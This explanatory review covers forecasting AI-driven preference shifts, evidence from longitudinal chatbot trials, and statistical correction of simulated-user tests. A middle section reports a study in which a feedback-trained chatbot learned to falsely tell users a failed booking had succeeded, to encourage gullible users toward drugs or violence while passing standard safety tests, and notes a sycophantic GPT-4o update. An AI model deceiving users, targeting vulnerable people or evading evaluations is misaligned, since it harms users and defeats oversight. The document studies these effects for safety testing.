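Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. If people who are shown a lot of political content tend to choose more of it later, the network learns that such content changes preferences, without anyone programming in that effect.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers start from a user's real history. The network estimates the user's next preferences, the new recommender picks items to offer, and the rule simulates a choice. They add this choice to the history and repeat the process as far into the future as they need. Many runs give a range of possible futures for each user. The new recommender may lead to histories unlike any in the records, so the method should work best when the records come from many different recommenders.

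The forecast doesn't show whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad shifts and instead name a few "safe" ones, then measure how far the forecast departs from them:

*D* = Σₜ E[*u*ₜ·*x*ₜ − *v*ₜ·*x*ₜ]

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user chooses at step *t*, *u*ₜ is their preferences under the new recommender, *v*ₜ is their preferences under a safe shift, and E is the average over possible futures. If the recommender has raised someone's interest in politics from 0.2 to 0.8, a political video adds 0.6 to the distance, because the user now likes it only as a result of that change.

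The researchers use two safe baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude because any change then counts as suspect. The other is "natural" change, which would ideally be how preferences develop in someone who could see and consider all the available content. No such person exists, so the researchers substitute a recommender that shows items at random.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

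Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, who followed a model from economics in which people gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. The researchers also made users more predictable, and therefore easier to keep engaged, when their preferences moved into certain regions. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences away from their starting point and into one of these regions. A short-sighted recommender, which maximised only immediate engagement, did this to a lesser degree.

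The table shows the total value of the chosen items, judged by three sets of preferences. The researchers trained the third recommender to score well on all three.

| Recommender | By the preferences it produced | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

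The long-term recommender would look better on engagement alone, but its users ended up choosing things that their earlier selves would have considered worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%.

These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a company could never see. When Carroll and colleagues used the trained network's estimates instead, the penalised recommender still did better, but the sizes of the shifts were very different. For the unpenalised long-term recommender, the estimated distance from natural preferences was 3.5, less than half the true distance of 8.6. For the penalised one, the estimate was 1.5 and the true distance was 0.7.

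This experiment does not show that the method works on people. The researchers built the simulated world to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways. They also assumed a rule linking preferences to choices, though the estimates were only slightly worse when the rule was somewhat wrong. Even writing such a rule would be difficult for a chatbot, because its users can type anything instead of choosing from a list as a recommender's users do, and what they type may reveal little about what they want.

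### Chatbots that learned to single out vulnerable users

The long-term recommender shifted its users' preferences because this raised its score. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots would learn to manipulate for a similar reason. They had a small Llama 3 model talk to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down, and trained it to give more of the replies that users liked. They repeated this cycle several times.

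Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and learned to encourage them to give in.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward them. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users' harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

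Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a test with 100 randomly chosen simulated users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the chatbot that targeted 2% of users, and its scores were no different from the original model's. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

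The experiment shows that training on exploitable feedback can teach a chatbot to identify users who give such feedback and treat them differently. The users were simulated, but the trained model and its replies were real. The experiment doesn't show how many people would reward harmful replies, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to do so. The researchers argue that even a very small minority would be enough for a chatbot to learn this behavior. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone's preferences would shift. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, the training was too unstable to produce much more harm.

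A few months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which probably contributed to this behavior. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI had changed several things at once and reported no targeting of vulnerable users, so the episode supports only part of what Williams and colleagues found.

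In experiments on personalised models, *PRISM-X* (2026) confirmed that simulated users are more sycophantic than real users and more like one another. They were also more eager for a relationship, and their feedback changed differently over several turns. Training a chatbot on simulated users could therefore teach it to flatter more than real users would reward, and could leave out the unusual users Williams and colleagues worried about. These differences may become more important, since *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a growing body of research suggesting that training language models with simulated users has substantial promise.

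### How small errors accumulate

A simulator can be fairly accurate about one conversation and badly wrong about a hundred. Suppose *x*(*t*) is how far a chatbot has shifted someone's preference after *t* conversations, measured in points on a 100-point scale:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *λx*(*t*) + *s*

Each conversation adds *s* points to the preference shift, and a share *λ* of the earlier shift survives from one conversation to the next. The total shift *x* stops growing when each conversation adds as much as fades in between, so *s* = (1 − *λ*)*x* and the total settles at *s*/(1 − *λ*).

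Suppose the true values for people are *s* = 2 and *λ* = 0.9, and a simulator has *s* = 3 and *λ* = 0.95.

| Conversations | Real shift | Simulated shift | Simulated ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 17.6 | 38.5 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 19.9 | 55.4 | 2.8 |
| No limit | 20 | 60 | 3 |

After one conversation, the simulator is wrong by one point, which a human experiment would need a large sample to detect. In the long run, it is wrong by 40 points. The error in *λ* looks smaller than the error in *s* but has a larger effect on the long-run total. Correcting only *s* would reduce the simulated total from 60 to 40, while correcting only *λ* would reduce it to 30. A test with one conversation provides no information about *λ*.

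For a simulated person, *λ* depends largely on how the tester handles memory. If each conversation starts with a fresh prompt, the language model retains nothing from earlier ones, so *λ* is 0. If the prompt includes full transcripts of earlier conversations, the model may forget much less than a person would. Simulated beliefs also drift over time regardless of what the chatbot writes, and a tester could mistake this simulation drift for either *s* or *λ*.

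The equation also assumes that every conversation has the same effect. If a person who likes the chatbot more also uses it more intensively, *s* grows with *x*. With *s* = 2 + 0.05*x* and *λ* = 0.9, the real shift would settle at 40 points instead of 20. With *s* = 2 + 0.1*x*, the shift would keep growing until it reached the end of the scale. If people get bored, *s* falls and the equation overstates the total shift.

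### Trials that measure how a shift builds up

The closest human evidence on *s* comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, for instance by expressing emotions and interest in the user, and others avoided one.

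At the end, desire for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale among people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions than among those who had talked to the avoiding ones. This is a preference shift in the strict sense, because it concerns what people want. A test with a single conversation would have missed it, since in a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, there was no significant difference a month later.

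Liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Their sadness at ending the conversations grew from week to week, but mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The researchers classified 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. A simulated person with a single score for how much it likes the chatbot couldn't reproduce this.

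Even this trial doesn't determine *s* and *λ*, because many pairs of values produce a shift of 5.8 points after 20 conversations. With *λ* = 0.9, each conversation would add 0.66 points and the shift would level off at 6.6. With *λ* = 0.99, each would add 0.32 points and the shift would eventually reach 32. The trial therefore can't distinguish a minor long-term effect from a large one, which is the same equifinality that affects calibration to a single average.

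Different outcomes also build up at different speeds. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 Americans either talk to an AI about personal matters every other day for three weeks or use no AI for the study. Compared with people who had a neutral AI, those with a sycophantic one became 0.37 points more inclined, on a seven-point scale, to turn to it for advice instead of to friends and family. This difference appeared early and persisted, as it would if *λ* were low and the shift soon levelled off. But people's sense that the sycophantic AI understood them kept growing over the three weeks, even though it remembered nothing from earlier conversations, so one pair of values for *s* and *λ* would not fit both outcomes.

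*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. But every group used a model, so the trial can't show how people would have changed without one.

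*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) has the same problem. In the study, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people, but holidays or the season could explain both changes. Those who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use at random. Loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end with a coefficient of 0.88, which shows that lonely people tend to stay lonely. The coefficient is not an estimate of *λ*, because it doesn't measure how long a shift caused by a chatbot lasts.

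Another possible source is *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), which asked participants every week how attached they felt to an AI. According to Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, 89 participants used AI actively for social and emotional purposes over five weeks and 60 used it as usual. Attachment rose with active use, and the weekly measurements show how it changed from week to week.

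### Trials that measure how long a shift lasts

Researchers can estimate *λ* by contacting people again after the conversations have stopped. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of one conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, *λ* would be about 0.97 per day. With one conversation a day and *s* = 2, the shift would then settle at 60 to 70 points. But if most of the effect disappeared overnight and the rest was permanent, daily conversations would keep adding to the permanent part, and the total would have no natural limit. Researchers need several follow-ups to tell these patterns apart.

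Other follow-ups had very different results. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026 and found that 14% of the AI systems' persuasive effect remained. In a separate experiment on charitable donations, neither AI systems nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still present after two weeks.

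*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which conversations made people more willing to admit they might be wrong. The effect was the same after two weeks as immediately afterwards. If it does not fade at all, *λ* is 1 and a shift would accumulate forever. However, the margin of error also allows for a loss of about half over the two weeks, which would make *λ* about 0.95 per day. With *s* = 2, the long-run shift could therefore be about 40 points or more. Most of these experiments also measured beliefs or attitudes after one conversation, and a preference that has become a habit over many conversations may fade more slowly.

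An efficient design would ask people what they want before and after every conversation. The change during each conversation would give *s*, and the change between conversations would give *λ*. *Talk2AI* (2026) comes close to this design. Its participants discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model over four weeks, and the published data include measures of persuasion for every session.

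Researchers can also take the AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than those who stopped for one, and spent more time with people. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. If AI had gone back to affecting them as it did before, the difference should have begun to shrink, so the break may have changed their habits. But two weeks without AI can't show what someone would want if they had never used it.

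All these trials provide the least evidence about the people who use chatbots most. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat records of people who had been drawn into delusions, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The records don't show whether such messages prolonged the conversation or were more common among people who would have kept talking anyway. An Oxford Internet Institute trial planned to last several months could help fill the gap between four-week experiments and these cases.

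### Which preference shifts are harmful

Even a perfect forecast of how people's preferences will change can't tell us whether the change is bad for them. Suppose someone values an evening with friends at 10 and an evening with a chatbot at 4. After a year of using the chatbot, they value an evening with friends at 5 and one with the chatbot at 8. Spending an evening with the chatbot instead of friends is then a loss of 6 by their original preferences but a gain of 3 by their new ones.

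*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this problem mathematically. Standard models of decision-making score every action with one fixed reward function, which represents what the person wants. The paper instead uses a family of reward functions, and the AI's actions can change which one the person has. The same event can therefore score differently depending on which function is used. A simulator can predict which reward function the person will have at each moment, but choosing which one should count is a value judgement that human data can't settle.

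Judging a system by people's original preferences protects them from one that changes their preferences and then satisfies the new ones. But it also penalizes a tutor who gives a bored student a love of mathematics, or a chatbot that helps someone lose their desire to drink. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that blindly followed this standard would try to keep people's preferences from changing.

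Comparing people with how they would have changed without the system accounts for ordinary growth, but the result depends on what would have taken the system's place. The lonely person might have joined a choir, watched television or used a rival chatbot. A recommender that shows random items is another possible substitute. The same shift may look harmful compared with one alternative and harmless compared with another. People can also change for the worse without the system. Someone sliding into a gambling addiction would be better off if a chatbot changed their preferences.

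Some researchers focus more on whose interests the change serves. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's preferences towards what is commercially or politically useful and then appears merely to satisfy them. On this view, a chatbot that makes people want more chatbot conversations deserves more suspicion than one that makes them want to exercise, even if the shifts are equally large. But a company can profit from a change that is also good for its customers, as a language school does.

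Letting people decide for themselves afterwards seems to respect their autonomy most, but the system that changed their preference may also have led them to approve of the change. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments show how the standards can conflict. When asked what they wanted, people valued emotional support far more from those close to them than from an AI. In another experiment, 500 people tried three kinds of AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them. Yet people who had used such an AI for three weeks were less satisfied with their social lives than those who had used a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. The sycophantic AI therefore does well when judged by users' choices, but badly when judged by their original wishes or their satisfaction with their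 social lives.

Well-being is a standard that doesn't depend on what people currently want, but measures of it can disagree too. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot can make people feel better about the conversation but also lonelier. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking AI had no effect on emotional or social health after a month, although it increased people's desire for AI companionship. That shift isn't harmful if only damage to health counts as harm, but it might be if people should keep control over their own wishes.

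Carroll and colleagues handle the disagreement by weighting current, initial and natural preferences equally, which they describe as hedging their bets. Equal weighting is also a value judgement, and different weights could reverse the ranking of two systems. A tester can at least choose the baselines before seeing the results and report a separate score for each, so that readers can see when the verdict depends on the choice.

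## Correcting simulated results with a sample of real people

Testers need to know how large preference shifts are, even though they may disagree about which ones are harmful, and simulated people usually exaggerate them. Testers can try to make the simulator more accurate before it runs, which is called calibration, or adjust its results afterwards, which is called statistical correction. To correct the results, they put some real people through the same conversations, measure how far off the simulator was for them, and subtract that error from the simulated estimate, without needing to know what caused it.

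### When simulated answers could replace human ones

Simulated results would need no correction if the simulator met two conditions. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out these conditions for research that uses a language model's output as data, and Hullman and colleagues apply them to simulated participants.

One condition is no leakage, meaning that the scenarios used to check the model against people are not in its training data. Otherwise the model will look more accurate than it is on new scenarios. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of US Congress bills and asked it to complete them. It reproduced 344 word for word. When they told it to ignore any information from after each bill's date, it still reproduced 330.

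A tester can rule out leakage by using a model whose weights are fixed and public, and writing the scenarios after its release. This is much harder with closed models, because their developers rarely disclose the training data, and scenarios sent to one model may end up in the training data of its successor.

The other condition is that the simulator's errors leave the estimated quantity unchanged. For an average, errors in opposite directions must cancel out. For the effect of a chatbot, the average error must be the same among people who talked to it as in the control group. Suppose simulated answers are 2 points too high after the chatbot and 2 points too low in the control group. The estimated effect is then 4 points too large, so a true effect of 2.5 points would appear as 6.5. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model is safe for every possible analysis only if it makes no errors at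 all.

Testers can rarely show that the second condition holds, because they would need human answers to the same questions, and if they had those answers, they wouldn't need the simulation. The two conditions also conflict in practice. Hullman and colleagues note that the largest proprietary models tend to imitate people best, but outsiders can't inspect their training data.

High accuracy does not remove the need for these conditions. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study that used machine-made labels to estimate how an outcome, such as whether a post contains hate speech, depends on other variables. The labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of studies, contained it in only about 40%. Hullman and colleagues put the bias in the estimate at roughly 30%.

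The labels in that study described texts, and a judge model in a manipulation test similarly labels a chatbot's replies. In a hypothetical example, version A of a chatbot manipulates in 20% of its replies and version B in 10%, and the judge labels 90% of each version's replies correctly. If all its errors on A are missed manipulation and all its errors on B are false alarms, the measured rates will be 10% for A and 20% for B, so A will wrongly appear less manipulative than B.

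Simulated results also depend on the choice of model and prompt. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good or bad news for a company, with nine prompts each, and related the labels to the company's later share returns. The estimated relationship varied in size and even in direction across models and prompts. A developer who tries many prompts could therefore find one that makes its chatbot look harmless. Correcting each result with human data mostly prevents this, because the corrected results all estimate the same quantity in humans, whichever prompt was used.

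### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known method of correction, prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, point out that survey statisticians had long used estimators of the same form. Suppose *y* is how far a real person's opinion moves, and *f* is how far it moves when the simulator plays that person. Then, across the population:

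average of *y* = average of *f* + average of (*y* − *f*)

The tester can estimate the average of *f* cheaply from a large number *N* of simulated people. Estimating the average of (*y* − *f*) takes *n* real people, each of whom the simulator also plays, using only what the tester knew about them before the conversation. The corrected estimate is:

*θ* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)

Suppose a chatbot moves 10,000 simulated people by 6.0 points on average. The tester then recruits 200 real people and finds that the simulator overshoots by an average of 3.5 points. The corrected estimate is 6.0 − 3.5 = 2.5 points.

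Without the correction, the large number of simulated people would make the wrong answer look precise. If their changes have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the average (its uncertainty due to chance) is 8/√10,000 = 0.08. The tester would report a 95% interval from 5.8 to 6.2.

The 200 real people could provide an estimate on their own, but the simulation can improve it by correcting for chance differences between the sample and the population. Suppose the 200 people moved 2.9 points on average, and their simulated counterparts moved 6.4. The 10,000 simulated people moved only 6.0, which suggests that the 200 were slightly easier to persuade than the population. The method therefore lowers the estimate by the 0.4-point difference, from 2.9 to 2.5.

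The simulator only has to predict who will move more than others, because the human sample can be used to correct a constant error. If the simulator overshot by exactly 20 points for everyone, the tester could measure that error in the human sample and subtract it, making the simulator as useful as a perfect one.

### When the correction pays

The real and simulated samples are separate, so their variances add up:

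(standard error)² = *σ*ᶠ²/*N* + (*σ*ʸ² + *σ*ᶠ² − 2*ρσ*ʸ*σ*ᶠ)/*n*

Here *σ*ʸ and *σ*ᶠ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated changes, and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's real change and their simulated one. If the standard deviations are 15 and 8 and the correlation is 0.6, the first term is 64/10,000 = 0.006 and the second is (225 + 64 − 144)/200 = 0.725. The standard error is then 0.86. Without the simulation, the 200 people would give a standard error of 15/√200 = 1.06, and reaching 0.86 would take about 308 people.

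If the correlation is only 0.2, the standard error rises to 1.10, and the tester would have done better to ignore the simulation. According to Song and colleagues, when the human sample is small compared with the simulated one, the correction helps if *σ*ᶠ² is less than 2*ρσ*ʸ*σ*ᶠ. In this example, that requires a correlation above about 0.27.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by adding a weight, *λ*, that determines how much the simulation counts:

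*θ* = (average of *y* in the human sample) + *λ* × (average of *f* among the *N* simulated people − average of *f* for the human sample)

With *λ* = 0 the tester uses only the human data, and with *λ* = 1 the formula gives the original method. The best weight for an average is the covariance of *y* and *f*, divided by (1 + *n*/*N*)*σ*ᶠ². At a correlation of 0.2, the weight is 0.37, so the estimate in the example falls from 2.9 to 2.75 instead of 2.5. The table shows the standard errors and, in brackets, the number of real people who would give the same precision.

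| Method | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real people alone | 1.06 (200) | 1.06 (200) |
| Untuned correction | 0.86 (308) | 1.10 (186) |
| Tuned correction | 0.85 (309) | 1.04 (208) |

The tuned version is never worse than human data alone if the sample is large, but in a small sample the tester can misjudge the weight. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for data that follow a bell curve, tuning helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.07 for 200 people and 0.24 for 20.

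With unlimited simulations, the tuned correction makes an estimate from *n* real people as precise as an estimate from *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) people without simulations, where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real responses. The effective sample size grows by about 10% when *ρ* is 0.3, 33% when it is 0.5, and 96% when it is 0.7.

Real applications are at the low end of this range. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, simulated answers to survey questions about food intake, living standards and the US Supreme Court, then corrected them with 100 human answers to each question. Before correction, the four simulation methods missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, averaged over the three questions. The tuned correction reduced this to between 3% and 5%, and much of the remaining error was probably due to chance. But the simulations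 added little to the human answers. Using them with the tuned correction was equivalent to having 1% to 14% more human answers, and with the untuned correction, 14% to 73% fewer.

Krsteski and colleagues also tested how best to divide a fixed number of human answers between fine-tuning the simulator and correcting its results. They got much better estimates by using most of the answers for correction than by using them all for fine-tuning, which is common practice but leaves an error of unknown size.

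The gain may be even smaller for persuasion, because simulated people's changes of opinion only weakly match those of the individuals they represent. Correlating simulated and real final opinions can also overstate the gain, because a simulator can predict final opinions fairly well just by repeating the starting ones. Testers can adjust for starting opinions without a simulator, so the simulator's benefit is only the improvement beyond that adjustment.

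### Mixed-subjects designs

A tester who plans to correct the results can decide in advance how many real and simulated people to use. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes treating human participants as the gold standard and a model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". Researchers first run a pilot study to measure how well the predictions match people's answers. They can then use that measurement and the cost of each kind of participant to calculate the cheapest mix that reaches a given precision.

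Broska and colleagues applied the method to moral dilemmas, combining 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, this gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions alone. For a simple average, a gain of that size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions.

Published applications to persuasion are hard to find. The closest from 2026 is a demonstration with invented data in van Loon and Kanopka's guide to their software, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026). It concerns a trial of a persuasive message, where a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. With a budget of $5,000, the software recommends 970 real people and 7,500 simulated ones, so 97% of the money still goes to real people. This design is expected to be as precise as a trial with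 about 1,900 real people, while spending the whole budget on human responses would pay for only 1,000. But van Loon and Kanopka built correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77 into the data, far above those in the survey and moral-dilemma studies.

The example also shows why testers should choose the method before they see the results. The true effect in the invented data is 0.30. With 200 people, the human data alone gave an estimate of 0.50, and six ways of using the predictions gave estimates between 0.15 and 0.37. Some of the intervals included zero and others didn't, so a developer who preferred to find no effect could have picked a method whose interval did.

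### Correcting a manipulation trial

A manipulation trial measures the difference between people who talked to the AI under test and a control group, and each group needs its own correction. Suppose simulated people move an average of 6.0 points with the AI and 1.0 in the control group, a difference of 5.0. Comparison with a sample of real people shows that the simulator overshoots by 3.5 points with the AI and by 0.5 in the control group. The corrected averages are 2.5 and 0.5, so the effect is 2.0. Subtracting 3.5 from both groups would leave the effect at 5.0, because the two corrections would cancel out.

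Correcting each arm separately also handles errors that arise because a simulated person's unstated traits can change with the version of the AI. These errors differ between arms, and the human data in each arm reveal them. The simulator may also predict people better in one arm than in the other, so van Loon and Kanopka offer a version of the correction with a separate weight for each arm.

Another method has each simulated person go through both conditions, which no real person can do without remembering the first. The estimate uses the difference between each person's two results, so traits that affect both equally cancel out. This helps when the two results rise and fall together from person to person.

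An effect is more uncertain than a single average because both arms add uncertainty. With 200 real people in each arm, and the same standard deviations and correlation of 0.6 in both, the standard error of the effect is about 1.2. The 95% interval around 2.0 would run from −0.4 to 4.4, so even the corrected trial couldn't rule out that the chatbot has no effect. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* proves that such estimators are unbiased even in small samples. That means they are right on average over many trials, though any single trial can still be well off.

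Correcting simulated results this way requires real people to talk to the AI under test. It can reduce the number of participants needed, but it can't be used for experiments that would be unethical to run on people, such as one in which a chatbot encourages self-harm.

The real participants also have to come from the same population as the simulated ones. In Doudkin and colleagues' study of sustainability chatbots, simulations of the real participants overstated the rise in support for climate policies by 3.6 points, while simulations of invented people showed a rise of 10.1 points. A tester who subtracted the 3.6-point error from the result for the invented people would get 6.5 points, more than four times the rise among the real participants.

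If some groups are more likely than others to take part, the tester can use weights to correct for it. The method that Egami and colleagues propose, design-based supervised learning, divides the simulation's error for each person by that person's chance of selection. The tester must know these chances and none can be zero, so a trial that excludes children can't correct a simulation of children.

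Weighting also fails if people's willingness to take part depends on how susceptible they are to manipulation, in ways the tester hasn't measured. Song and colleagues show that when the missing answers differ systematically from the observed ones, every method gives biased results, including an analysis of the human data alone.

Researchers need to choose the topics in the human sample as carefully as the people. Pohl and colleagues found errors that varied by topic and cancelled out only in the full sample, so a correction from conversations about football may not fit conversations about medicines. Instead of a single correction, Hullman and colleagues describe modelling how the error depends on the scenario and the person, then adjusting each simulated answer accordingly. This requires more human data, and a flexible model can fit chance differences in a small sample as if they were real.

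Finally, the simulator must not be trained on data from the people used to correct it. If a tester fine-tunes it on 200 participants and then measures its error on the same 200, the error will look too small. In a test on housing data, Song and colleagues found that reusing data this way made confidence intervals too narrow. Testers can avoid this by dividing the participants into groups and measuring the error for each group with a simulator trained only on the other groups.

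### Why last year's correction may fail

A simulator's error can change with each new version of the AI. The error depends on how people and the simulator each respond to a particular system, and a new version can change either response without changing the other. Measuring the error once and subtracting it from the results for every later version would save money, but the corrected results could be wrong.

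Suppose last year's chatbot moved simulated people by 6.0 points and real people by 2.5, and the new one moves simulated people by 8.0. If the simulator still overestimates the effect by 3.5 points, the new chatbot moves real people by 4.5. If it still overestimates by the same factor, the human effect is 3.3. Both assumptions could be wrong. The new chatbot might simply repeat itself more. Repetition moved Moore and colleagues' prompted simulators more than real arguments did, but it might only bore people, so the human effect could still be 2.5 or lower. Or the chatbot might rely more on emotional appeals, which seem to work better on people than on models, and the human effect could have grown faster than the simulated one.

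The simulator can change as well. Ludwig and colleagues cite research in which the same prompt to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month, although OpenAI had announced no change to the model. A tester therefore has to simulate the human participants and the larger population with the same model version, at about the same time.

A quick check on a few new participants is unlikely to detect that a correction has gone out of date. With the example's standard deviations and its correlation of 0.6, a sample of 50 people would measure the new overshoot only to within about 3.3 points either way, so an increase from 3.5 to 5.5 could easily go unnoticed. A tester who collects a sample large enough for a reliable check already has most of what a new correction requires.

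*Wrong Together* (2026) studies a cheaper rule, which is to test an estimate with real people when several simulators disagree about it. The paper notes that both this rule and any correction need checking against human evidence. The rule would also miss any bias the simulators share.

### Rare and severe harm

Very different patterns of change can have the same average, so a tester who cares about large changes has to correct the estimate of how often those occur directly. The tester records a 1 for each real or simulated person whose change exceeded some limit and a 0 for everyone else. The frequency of large changes is the average of these numbers, so the same formulas apply.

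As with calibration, the correction is unreliable when the sample contains few cases of harm. If a chatbot seriously harms one person in 100, a sample of 200 may include no victims, and the simulator may also have predicted no harm for any of the 200. The measured error is then zero, so the correction leaves the simulator's estimate unchanged and gives it a misleadingly narrow interval. But with no victims among 200 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 people in a million users.

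Even a fairly good simulator adds little here. Suppose it predicts serious harm for 20 of 1,000 people, including 5 of the 10 who are actually harmed. The correlation between predicted and actual harm is then about 0.34, and with the tuned correction, a sample of 200 people gives about as precise an estimate as 226 people would without it.

The simulator is more useful for deciding whom to recruit. A random sample of 200 would include about four of the people it flags. If the tester instead recruited 22 of them and 178 others, then weighted the results to correct for the extra flagged people, the estimate would be about as precise as one from a random sample of 320. But the tester would be deliberately recruiting people because they were flagged, and the system is expected to harm one in four of them.

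## What simulated tests can support in a release decision

With enough human data, a developer can correct a simulated result and learn roughly how far a chatbot moves people's opinions. The developer still has to decide whether that result justifies releasing the chatbot. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how companies' safety reports turn test scores into claims about capability, remaining risk or release. Simulated conversations that are good evidence for a modest claim can be almost no evidence for a bolder one.

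### Four claims and what each requires

The most modest claim a simulated test can support is that the system produced manipulative text in the test conversations. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote empathic and coercive arguments when researchers told it to persuade a user to join ISIS. To make such a claim, a tester needs the transcripts, the instructions the system received and a judge who reliably recognises manipulation. The simulated user doesn't have to be realistic, because the claim covers only what the system wrote.

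To claim that version B manipulates more often than version A, a developer must test both with the same instructions, simulated users and judge. The difference should also hold with a second simulator, since rankings of AI systems have changed when testers replaced or retrained the simulator. Simulated users make it easier to run the many conversations needed to detect a small difference. If A manipulates in 9% of conversations and B in 12%, a tester needs about 1,600 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

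Claiming that people would shift by a given amount requires real participants, a control group and enough data to correct the simulation in both groups. The estimate then applies to the kinds of people, topics and conversations in the trial. More evidence about the AI's behaviour can't replace human data, because Google DeepMind found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict their effect.

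The boldest claim is that harm after release will stay below a threshold. Suppose a trial shows that one conversation moves people by 2 points on a 100-point scale. The developer would still need to know how many conversations people will have, how much of the shift fades between them, and how large the accumulated shift must be to harm someone. Whether harm stays below the threshold also depends on who will use the system, whether anyone will misuse it, and how much of the resulting harm the developer would notice.

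### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

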